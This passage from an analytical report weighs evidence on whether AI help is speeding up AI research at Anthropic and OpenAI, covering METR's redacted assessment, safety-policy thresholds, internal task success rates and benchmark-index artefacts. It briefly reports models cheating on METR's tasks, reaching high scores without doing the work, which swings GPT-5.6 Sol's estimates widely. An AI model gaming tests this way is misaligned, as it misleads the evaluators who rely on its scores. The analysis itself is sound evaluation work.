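If f is 55% and s is 12, research goes 2.0 times as fast. If s is 6, it goes 1.8 times as fast, so doubling personal productivity from there would add only about 10% to the pace of research. Even if the staff work took no time, research would go only 2.2 times as fast, because the 45% of the original time spent waiting would remain. The 55% was chosen to make the example come out at 2, and researchers can escape part of the limit by running more experiments while they wait. Still, the example shows why the polls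 are compatible with METR's estimate but cannot confirm it.

### What readers cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any information that was not public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended on it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Bot Mutiny lists the main subjects METR could not describe: important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without these, readers cannot check how METR divided the speed-up between causes, or whether a shortage of data or computation is likely to slow Anthropic down. They also have no figures for separate stages of training, so they cannot tell whether AI helps with all of the work or only one part. METR said the public had to rely on its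 judgement much more than would be ideal.

Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the matter. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. But other experts, including some who don't need Anthropic's cooperation, could have tested those interpretations. METR acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

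Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to measure. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that the details of what drove the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that explaining them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

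This argument for secrecy is convincing for descriptions of new training methods. It is less convincing for broad totals, such as the yearly gain in training efficiency, because a competitor would learn little from them about how to achieve the same gains. Such totals could still reveal something about Anthropic's commercial position. The company was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, so it had business reasons for secrecy as well as safety reasons.

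Critics disagree about how much to blame Anthropic. Zvi praises the company for allowing the investigation and would have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them if there would have been no report without them. He also supports journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the full evidence. Brinsa is more concerned about delay, since a model can help build its successor inside the company long before outsiders know the model exists. The Indian Express reports a broader complaint that Anthropic is speeding up development while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks the industry to slow down.

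### Anthropic's own estimates and its safety threshold

In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that help from AI had sped up its work considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version, which Anthropic shared with METR, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

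The public statement was therefore accurate but easy to misread, because a reader could not tell whether "not yet" meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative, and that the public report as a whole understated the acceleration. According to Zvi, Anthropic gave a lower bound of 1.5 in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card about six weeks before METR's assessment. That bound and the Haiku 5.5 card's figure of 1.7 were public, so METR's headline result was less surprising to people who had followed the system cards.

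The exact number matters because one of the thresholds in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. The policy is the company's own set of rules on the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that from her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed this threshold already.

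METR's formal position is more cautious and concerns earlier models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts Anthropic's conclusion that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In its May review, METR had warned that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of a substantial speed-up before AI could fully automate research.

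If the threshold is a doubling, as the wording of the August report suggests, whether it has been met depends on what has to double. METR's central estimate is that the total rate of progress has risen by a factor of about 2. If only the part due to AI counts, METR's guess that AI accounts for 80% of the speedup lowers the factor to about 1.7. Comparing with research done without any AI could raise it above 2, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. The plausible range for the total is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to settle the question under any of these definitions.

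McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, covering how fast it was progressing, where it stood under the policy, and new safety measures. That analysis would be a useful check on METR only if Anthropic explained which definition it uses and what it assumes about the period before October 2025.

### Whether the same thing is happening elsewhere

METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and statements from its competitors are not comparable measurements. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards building, by March 2028, an AI researcher that can advance machine learning and alignment, which is research on making AI systems behave as people intend. This is a goal, and it doesn't show how much faster OpenAI's models are improving now. Google DeepMind joined OpenAI in supporting Amodei's call to slow down,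 which suggests concern about the pace, but companies can have that concern even if AI isn't speeding up their own research.

Public scores provide a little more evidence. If AI were speeding up research only at Anthropic, the company should gradually pull ahead of its competitors. Yet in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 174 on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI may be getting similar help from its own models, or something else may have helped the whole industry, such as new training methods that spread quickly. Anthropic may also have unreleased models well ahead of the ones it sells, in which case the tie is weak evidence of how the two companies compare.

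An assessment of OpenAI with the same kind of access could help choose between these explanations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that he supported giving independent evaluators access like that of employees. If they found that OpenAI's rate of progress had also roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, Anthropic's weak starting position in 2025 would no longer be enough to explain the speedup. The evaluators would still need to work out how much of the gain came from AI and how much from people. METR could only guess at this after eleven weeks inside Anthropic.

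## The view that the speed-up is confined to well-specified tasks

METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled applies only to well-specified tasks. Some researchers and commentators think the whole speed-up since 2024 is limited to such tasks. In their view, developers made models better very quickly at work that a program can score, while progress on the messier parts of research continued at roughly its old pace.

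There is strong evidence that AI systems are worse at messy work, but it is much harder to show that they are also improving more slowly at it. The best data on real research tasks begin only in January 2026, and no comparable data exist from 2023 or 2024, so nobody can check directly whether the 2024 speed-up extended to this kind of work.

### Why training and testing favour the same tasks

RL depends on scoring a model's attempts, so it is easiest to use where a program can do the scoring. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits RL with the gains in coding and mathematics. It adds that RL is harder to apply when nobody can say exactly what counts as success, or when the answer takes a long time to emerge, as with decisions about what to research next.

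People who build benchmarks also need to score many models on many tasks, and automatic grading is cheap and consistent. Developers and evaluators therefore both work with the part of research that can be graded automatically, even if no test question enters the training data. A rise in benchmark scores can then reflect real improvement on that part without extending to the rest of research.

METR has published a list of differences between its test tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes in *Against the METR graph*. A program scores every test task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be. None of them involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin concludes that METR's chart is almost worthless as evidence about whether AI will replace workers. That seems too harsh, since the chart can still be used to compare models on METR's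 test tasks.

METR also rated its tasks for messiness on a 16-point scale. According to Second Thoughts, the average was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas METR would give "write a good research paper" between 9 and 15. METR found fairly consistent results for tidier and messier tasks, which counts somewhat against the view that the speed-up is confined to well-specified tasks. But none of the tasks was as messy as writing a good research paper, and the models dated from early 2025 or before, when companies had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning.

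Second Thoughts gives another reason to expect uneven progress, by analogy with manufacturing. The cost of making a product tends to fall as total production grows, but it falls faster for solar panels than for wind turbines. AI could likewise improve at every kind of work, but more slowly at some than at others.

### A forecast from 2025

When METR evaluated o3 in the spring of 2025, one of its researchers predicted that time horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, which companies could use for reinforcement learning. But the researcher expected that "capability on more realistic tasks will follow the long-term 7-month doubling time".

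The forecaster had noticed a growing gap between models' skill at well-defined tasks and their usefulness on METR's own code. Recent models also tended to cheat, getting a high score without doing the task as intended, which suggested that they were learning some habits from RL that were useless in real work. The forecaster expected the fast trend to break once companies learned to apply RL to realistic tasks or the returns from RL diminished, but had no idea when.

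If one horizon doubles every 3.5 months and the other every 7 months, the ratio between them also doubles every 7 months, because 1/3.5 − 1/7 = 1/7. Over the 19 months from April 2025 to November 2026, the ratio would grow by a factor of about 6.6.

The part of this view about well-specified tasks has held up well. On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, many of them much longer than its earlier ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. Testing the part about realistic tasks requires a record of real work, which OpenAI began to publish in September.

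### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

The tasks in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) come from its researchers' work with coding agents, so nobody designed them as a test. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, wherever it could find evidence of the true outcome. OpenAI then grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and chart points based on fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

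Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months. These successes are therefore not comparable with those on METR's tasks, which a model has to complete alone. In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction.

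The judging method brings back some of the bias that real tasks were supposed to remove. Tasks with clear outcomes are easier to classify than tasks whose value is a matter of opinion, so these figures probably leave out the messiest work too.

The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, from March to October, the success rate of agents working on their own rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

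The Russian site ixbt.com, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building environments for training and testing models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

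Checkability alone can't explain this order. Agents did worst at writing code for running a model, even though a program can test whether that code is correct and fast. They did well at communication, although no program can decide whether a summary of findings is good. The AI judge may have been lenient about written work, or the communication tasks may have been shorter. But WeirdML V2 doesn't fit the checkability explanation either, since a computer scores it and its results showed no speed-up.

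A more plausible version of the argument is about how completely a task is specified. A benchmark task usually comes with everything needed to solve it, whereas code for a company's own systems has to work with a lot of other code and meet requirements that experienced staff know but may never have written down.

### Naam's comparison with the charts

The writer Ramez Naam has made the most detailed case that benchmark trends overstate what AI can do in real research. In September he read OpenAI's first set of figures as roughly flat. In November, his *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026) used the updated figures to estimate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. A similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model gave about nine minutes for work inside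 Google. That chart covers only one period, so it provides no evidence about growth.

For comparison, Naam estimated METR's 80% horizon for models with today's ECI scores, using the rule that the horizon doubles about every 5 points. The estimated benchmark horizon was roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the earlier figure, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the earlier figure.

Naam used an 80% success rate on both sides, so that choice does not explain these ratios, but it does explain part of the contrast with better-known numbers. METR's new figure, a 40-hour working week, is 150 times as long as 16 minutes. If it is a 50% horizon, like most of METR's headline figures, it is not directly comparable with Naam's estimate. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% ones, which would reduce the factor of 150 to between 25 and 38. That range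 includes Naam's 33, so METR's new tasks would support his estimate for the benchmark side.

Another part of the gap may come from whose working time the researchers counted. METR's task lengths are based on how long generally skilled people take, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field could be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own experts, a factor of ten would shrink the gap from 33 to about 3. If they refer to an ordinary programmer, the gap stays at 33. OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take, so messiness alone could account for a gap of anywhere between about 3 and 33.

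The 2025 forecast is compatible with a gap of 33. If the gap grew by a factor of 6.6 in 19 months, it started at about 5. METR had already found a difference of that size between outside contractors and the people who maintained its code.

### Whether real tasks are improving more slowly

Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend implied, and fell even further short of the growth in *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast progress by the AI Futures Project. A constant gap would soon matter little, because a horizon that doubles every few months makes up a factor of 33 in about five doublings.

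OpenAI's two pairs of success rates allow a rough check. If each group of tasks behaves like a single task whose length is the geometric mean of the group's range (2.8 or 5.7 hours), METR's time-horizon formula gives a curve for each month that passes through that month's two success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
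| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, slower than the 3.6 months on METR's new tasks but faster than the seven months in the forecast. The 80% horizon hardly grew, as Naam found. The two horizons could grow at such different rates because success on longer tasks improved more than the March curve would predict. In March, doubling the length of a task halved the odds of success, while in October it reduced them by a little over a third.

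However, the 80% horizon lies far outside the range of these two groups, so a small error changes it a lot. If the October success rate on the longer tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time would be under eight months. The 50% horizon would change by only about five minutes. An estimate from OpenAI's full charts, which also group tasks of other lengths, should be less sensitive to such errors, but the growth rate of the 50% horizon is still more reliable.

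An 80% success rate is also harder to reach in real work because some requests are ambiguous or impossible. If 10% of requests are, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are, it must complete all the others. An agent could then improve a great deal at longer tasks while its measured 80% horizon stayed at a few minutes. Naam adjusted his estimate for this problem and says the uncertainty does not change his overall conclusions much.

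### How the pool of tasks changes

OpenAI's researchers picked tasks that they thought were worth giving to an agent, which probably leaves out much of what agents do worst. High-level planning, for example, was still a minimal part of agents' output in August. The success rates are therefore likely to be too high for research as a whole.

The tasks in the pool may also get harder as agents improve. A researcher who trusts an agent with a simple four-hour task in March may give it a much less well-defined one in October, and OpenAI reports that staff increasingly delegate higher-level and longer tasks. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher was running the equivalent of 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. With so much more delegation, the October pool almost certainly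 includes kinds of work that few people gave to agents in the spring. If that work is harder, success rates would understate how much the agents had improved.

The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from researchers changing what they delegate. Use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs grew notably between January and August, and agents do especially well at both.

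A change in the mix of easy and hard tasks could greatly distort measured progress. Suppose, as an invented example, that agents' success rate rises from 60% to 80% on easy tasks and from 10% to 25% on hard ones, all of the same length. If easy tasks fall from 60% of the pool to 20%, the overall success rate drops from 40% to 36%, even though agents improved on both kinds. If easy tasks instead rise from 20% of the pool to 60%, the overall rate nearly triples, from 20% to 58%.

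Grouping tasks by length, as OpenAI does, cannot correct for this. The company could largely settle the question by saving a sample of tasks from March, with the code and files as they were then, and giving the same tasks to its October agents. Without such a test, the five-month doubling time is consistent both with progress on real tasks being as fast as on benchmarks and with the forecast's seven-month doubling time.

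### Tasks that need judgement

METR has tried to measure some of the missing work. The November report by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that need judgement and are relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's employees scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

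Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on the trial in which experts rejected two AI-written NeurIPS papers, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. He said a fuller understanding would need much more work.

These results support the claim that judgement lags behind coding, but they don't measure how fast judgement improves. As with the Erdős problems, a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came, so models could improve for a long time before the first success. Anthropic's test of research judgement does suggest improvement, since its best model in April 2026 did better than its best model in November 2025.

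OpenAI's researchers also see judgement as the main weakness. They told the company that agents lack "research taste" and that their work needs close review before anyone uses it at a larger scale. Most still thought they were better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue. One pre-training researcher agreed but had no confidence that this would stay true for long.

### Whether well-specified tasks are enough

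A speed-up limited to well-specified tasks could still make AI research much faster. OpenAI uses Epoch AI's division of research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. People could keep making the decisions while agents do most of the building and running. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez expects each model to help produce the next one sooner if Anthropic can hand a large share of its coding and experiments to AI.

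AI research is also unusually suited to this division of work, because many of its results can be scored. When each trial takes little compute, an agent with poor judgement can make up for it by trying many more ideas, as in Anthropic's experiment on weak supervisors. A full training run takes too much compute for that approach, so someone has to choose carefully which ideas to try.

Gains on well-specified tasks could spread if developers turned more kinds of messy work into scored tasks. Developers would need many new training environments to do this. Agents succeeded at only 29% of OpenAI's tasks that involved building such environments, so for now the work depends heavily on people.

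OpenAI's staff value what agents can already do. In a survey of 101 people in its research organisation, the median respondent said they would give up 30% of their team's computation to keep the best coding agents for three months. A separate question about giving up headcount had a median answer of 40%. The trades were hypothetical, so the answers show how useful staff find the agents more than how much faster research goes.

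OpenAI's results have changed much less than its use of agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the company's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the ECI. That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year since late 2024, and some of the difference may come from using another version of the index. This is weak evidence that faster coding has not yet led to much faster progress at OpenAI. However, most of the growth in agent use came after May, and its full effect may appear only in later models.

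People still supply most of the important ideas. Researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, and used AI to carry out those ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some pre-training researchers developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

OpenAI expects that the work hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the main bottleneck. If agents keep improving only at well-specified tasks, further gains in coding will eventually do little to speed up research, however fast benchmark scores rise.

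## Whether the data can tell a jump from a faster rate

The four views differ on the shape of the speed-up as well as its cause. Anthropic's evidence favours a higher rate over a one-time jump, mainly because of three models the company has not released. But that evidence is too limited to show whether the rate is steady or still rising.

### Three curves through the same year

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and then gains 29 points in the next year. The numbers are invented, but they are close to Anthropic's own estimates. In a jump, the index gains 14 points at once and otherwise keeps rising by 15 a year. With a new slope, it rises by 29 points a year throughout. With compounding, the rate starts at 15 and keeps growing, so that after t years it is 15·e^(1.2t) points a year. The total gained by then is

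gain = 12.5 × (e^(1.2t) − 1)

The table places the jump halfway through the year.

| Months since the change | Jump | New slope | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| 9 | 25.3 | 21.8 | 18.2 |
| 12 | 29 | 29 | 29 |
| 15 | 32.8 | 36.3 | 43.5 |
| 18 | 36.5 | 43.5 | 63 |

All three curves reach 29 points at 12 months, but six months later they are far apart, and the compounding index is gaining about 90 points a year. The first-year scores are less useful for telling the curves apart than the table might suggest, because nobody knows in advance when a jump will come. A jump late in the year looks a lot like compounding, since in both cases the scores rise slowly at first and end the year high.

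Errors in the scores make it harder to choose between the explanations. For models released in 2026, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend 1.5 to 3 points either side of the score, which corresponds to a standard error of one to two points. If the year's gain could be anywhere from 27 to 31 points, the jump predicts a gain of 34.5 to 38.5 points at 18 months, the new slope 40.5 to 46.5, and compounding 56 to 70. Compounding would still be easy to distinguish, but a measured gain of 39 or 40 points, which would have its own error, could fit either the jump or the new slope.

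The data would also fit a mixture of a jump and a faster rate. A jump of 7 points followed by a slope of 22 points per year gives 29 points after one year and 40 after 18 months. In Epoch AI's comparison, a mixture of this kind best predicted scores after 2024, so there may have been both a jump and a faster rate.

Having only a few models is as much of a problem as noise. Two models released two months apart should differ by 2.5 points at the old rate and 4.8 at the new one. If each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, their difference has a standard error of 2.1, about as large as the gap between the two predictions. With six months between the models, the predictions are 7.5 and 14.5 points, and the scores are usually precise enough to distinguish the two rates.

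### Eight months of progress in two

The most prominent case of a rate estimated from two models involves Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and published estimates of how much faster the company's index, the AECI, had grown. *Over eight months of progress in two* reports that the slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86, if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, if it changes one model later, at Opus 4.6. Moving the break by one model more than doubles the apparent speed-up because the later line is then fitted almost entirely to Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

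The "over eight months" in the title comes from the steeper estimate, since two months at 4.28 times the old pace is 8.6 months of progress. The two scores, read off Anthropic's chart, are about 153 and 161. That 8-point gain is roughly six months of progress at the old rate, and Todd also arrived at six months. With a standard error of 1.5 points on each score, the true gain could be from about 4 to 12 points, which would put the pace over those two months between 1.5 and 4.7 times the old one. Todd points out that a full release might have taken another month, and 8 points in three months is only about twice the old rate.

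The analysis concluded that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier, but that if it wasn't, time horizons would double every month. Seven doublings from Mythos Preview's estimated 87 hours would give 11,136 hours, or 278 working weeks. Seven months after the announcement, the best models were finishing tasks of about one working week on METR's new set. The two figures come from different tasks and the starting point was a guess, but neither problem could explain a 278-fold difference, so time horizons did not keep doubling every month.

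### A larger model

Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or an unusually large increase in training computation. Leaked information reported in *Over eight months of progress in two* supports the last explanation. It indicated that Mythos Preview belonged to Capybara, a new tier of models larger than the Opus models. According to a comment on the analysis, a company that has been training medium-sized models and then adds a large one gets a one-time jump on the index, and must keep training still larger models to repeat it.

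The next Opus model fits this explanation. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and placed it about 1 point above the old trend line, within the error, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Models of the usual size had apparently kept improving at the usual rate. This is little evidence either way on whether Mythos Preview sped up Anthropic's research, because nine days is too short for its help to have affected Opus 4.7, even allowing for some earlier use inside the company.

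It is less clear that the training run was unusually large. Greenblatt guessed that it took about 10^27 arithmetic operations, roughly in line with Epoch AI's long-run trend for the largest models of that date. The run could still have been large by Anthropic's standards. METR has ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the year's speed-up, but a company can put an unusually large share of a normal year's computation into one model.

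### Why the two indices seem to disagree

Mythos Preview was far above the trend on Anthropic's index, but outside estimates put it close to the trend on Epoch AI's. Epoch AI had no official score for it. The figure that circulated, about 161, came from Ramez Naam, who converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale. As a reader pointed out under Todd's article, Anthropic's chart and Naam's therefore use the same data for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's compares it only with the company's own earlier models, while Naam's also includes OpenAI's and Google's.

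The table compares Anthropic's models with Epoch AI's line for record-setting reasoning models. The line uses data up to September 2026 and includes Claude Fable 5 itself.

| Model | Date | ECI score | Epoch AI's line on that date | Distance from the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 150.0 | 154.3 | 4 points below |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | 2 points below |
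| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | about 161 (Naam) | 159.5 | 1.5 points above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 155.9 | 159.9 | 4 points below |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 | 0.5 points above |

From Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's best score rose by 11 points in four and a half months, or about 30 points a year, while the trend line rose at 14 points a year. Both figures can be right, because Anthropic started about four months behind the leaders and finished slightly ahead of them. A company can't repeat that kind of gain once it has caught up. Todd suggested checking whether the next one or two big releases were also above trend on the ECI. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's next model to set a record, was almost exactly on trend.

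Naam's estimate is itself doubtful. *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that its score for an older model, Claude 3 Opus, didn't match the public one. Todd had also heard that 161 was slightly too high because of a mistake in Anthropic's scale. Anthropic had given the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points, but Epoch AI gives it 134.3 and assigns 130 to the June version. If Anthropic also set GPT-5 at 150, as Epoch AI does, it stretched a 15.7-point gap to 20 points, which makes every gain look 27% too large. A full correction would lower Mythos Preview to about 158.6, just under the line. The mistake can't explain the speed-up on Anthropic's own index, though, because it stretches earlier and later gains by the same proportion.

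The indices may also measure somewhat different abilities. Todd's best guess was that Anthropic's includes more coding and long tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics near the top of its scale. If so, Mythos Preview may have advanced more in the skills that matter most for automating research than its position on Epoch AI's trend line suggests. Anthropic may equally have tuned its models more closely to its own internal tests. Outsiders can't check either possibility without access to those tests.

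### What the unreleased models add

A calculation supports Zvi's point that the released models alone are compatible with a single step at Mythos Preview. Anthropic measured the step at 5.8 points, and its old trend in that version of the index was 13.6 points a year. If the step falls in the middle of a year of evenly spaced models, and the pace before and after it matches the old trend, a straight line fitted through those models is about 1.5 to 1.6 times as steep as that trend. Anthropic's estimate in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card was 1.7 times, so one step could account for most of the estimated increase.

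Data from later models can distinguish a jump from a lasting change because a jump adds less to the average rate as time passes. In the example at the start of this section, the index gains 1.9 times as much in the first year as it would have at the old rate under all three curves. After a jump, the average rate falls to 1.6 times the old rate by 18 months and 1.5 times by two years. With a new slope it stays at 1.9 times, and with compounding it reaches 2.8 times by 18 months.

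If progress had jumped once and then returned to its old pace after Mythos Preview, the three unreleased models that METR added should have lowered its estimate of the ratio. Instead, the estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9.

That is the best evidence against a single jump at Anthropic, but it comes from only three of the company's models. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A second jump, from another large training run or a new method, would raise the ratio just as a faster rate would. The shortage of hard tests also affects these models most, because they score at the top of the scale.

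### Points without a natural unit

All of this assumes that 10 points on an index represent the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nothing guarantees this. A degree Celsius is the same amount of heating at any temperature, but no one has found an equivalent unit for ability. If one student gets 6 out of 10 in a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to say 50% better.

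An uneven scale can make steady progress look like acceleration. Suppose AI improves at a constant pace, but points above 150 on some index are half as hard to gain as points below it. If the index rose by 15 points a year up to 150, it would rise by 30 a year afterwards, even though it still ranked every model correctly.

The size of a point on the ECI depends on the formula that converts benchmark scores into capability. Under the current formula, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit, and a rise from 27% to 88% counts as three. Other formulas fit the benchmark data about as well but would give different distances. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, because the chart keeps its broad shape even if ranks replace the scores. A larger problem is that people keep building new benchmarks to suit the models available at the time.

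Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, at about the same time as the reasoning models that do well on them. Lewis finds that the new tests have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of older tests in Epoch AI's formula, so they separate models more sharply. If the ECI increasingly depends on the skills reasoning models are best at, it will count progress in those skills as progress in general ability. WeirdML V2, a single test that did not change in this way, showed no speed-up, as this explanation predicts. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and the WeirdML series is short. Still, a bend in the ECI should not be read as a direct measurement of a change in general ability, because the mix of tests behind it has changed too.

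Comparisons that use only the order of scores avoid this difficulty, because they don't depend on how much improvement a point represents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI on 23 April 2026, sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Naam's estimate of 161 for Mythos Preview is about right, OpenAI had already matched it, which is hard to reconcile with a jump that put Anthropic half a year ahead of the industry.

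### The limits of METR's tasks

Time horizons have a natural unit, hours, but Lewis thinks the 2024 bend in METR's chart could be an artefact of the same kind. METR joined several sets of tasks end to end. The easiest quarter or so are single actions that take a person seconds, and most of the rest are longer projects made of many steps. The trend bends roughly when models finish the short tasks and start to succeed at the longer ones.

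A small gain in per-step accuracy raises scores more on long tasks than on short ones. If a single mistake fails the task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 35% of ten-step tasks, and a model that does so 95% of the time completes 60%. On one-step tasks, the same improvement raises the score by only 5 points. Steady progress could therefore look faster once models reach the long tasks. If Lewis is right, the ECI and METR's horizons share a distortion, and their agreement that progress sped up in 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

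METR's formula also fits one curve to tasks of every length, so passing more short tasks can lower a model's time horizon. When someone edited the data so that Opus 4.6 passed all the short tasks it had failed, the model's time horizon fell by about 25%. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

The choice of success rate can also change the shape of the trend. The 50% horizons look like a lasting rise in the rate, but the forum post *METR Time Horizons* describes the 80% horizons as a standstill after GPT-4, a surge up to o3, and then a return to the earlier slope. In December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had a record 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models.

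The suite has few tasks longer than about 16 hours, so estimating a longer horizon depends on extending the curve past them. Suppose a model completes 70% of 16-hour tasks. METR's formula puts its 50% horizon at 37 hours if that is four times its 80% horizon, and at 68 hours if it is nearly eleven times as long, as it was for Opus 4.5. The upper limit for Opus 4.5's horizon was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to noise from limited data. For Mythos Preview, METR could establish only a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is consistent with both Todd's earlier estimate of 40 hours, based on the model's AECI score, and the 87 hours that *Over eight months of progress in two* had estimated.

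Cheating can matter even more. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. That range covers more than four and a half doublings, or well over a year of progress at any recent pace. The model looks slightly worse than Opus 4.6 did in February if the lower figure is used, and like a huge jump if the higher one is. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the scoring rule will also change the slope of the trend.

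### What would separate the curves

The quickest check is how long the index takes to gain its next ten points. In the example, an index that has just gained 29 points in a year takes eight months to gain ten more after a jump, about four months with a new slope, and little more than two with compounding. Anthropic's index has been close to these rates, and its year of faster growth ended in October 2026. Gaining ten more points by the end of 2026 would favour compounding, and taking until the summer of 2027 would favour a jump. By April 2027 the three predictions for the whole period would differ by 7 points or more, enough to stand out from the noise if several models' scores fit the same prediction.

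Telling a jump from a faster rate requires knowing how much computation was used to train each model, and when it finished training or staff began using it, since release dates can lag by months. If the jump at Mythos Preview came from the move to a larger model size, models trained with about the same amount of computation as each other should still improve at the old rate. If those models also improve faster, that would suggest better methods.

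Epoch AI or Anthropic could test whether its index's scale produced the bend by recalculating the index without the benchmarks that appeared after the suspected change. Old models may still be available, and running them alongside recent ones on new tasks that none had trained for would show whether the gaps between recent models are wider than those between earlier ones. For time horizons, METR would need to add many more tasks that take several days or weeks, time people on them, and set a rule for handling cheating before seeing the results.

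## How much AI assistance speeds up AI research

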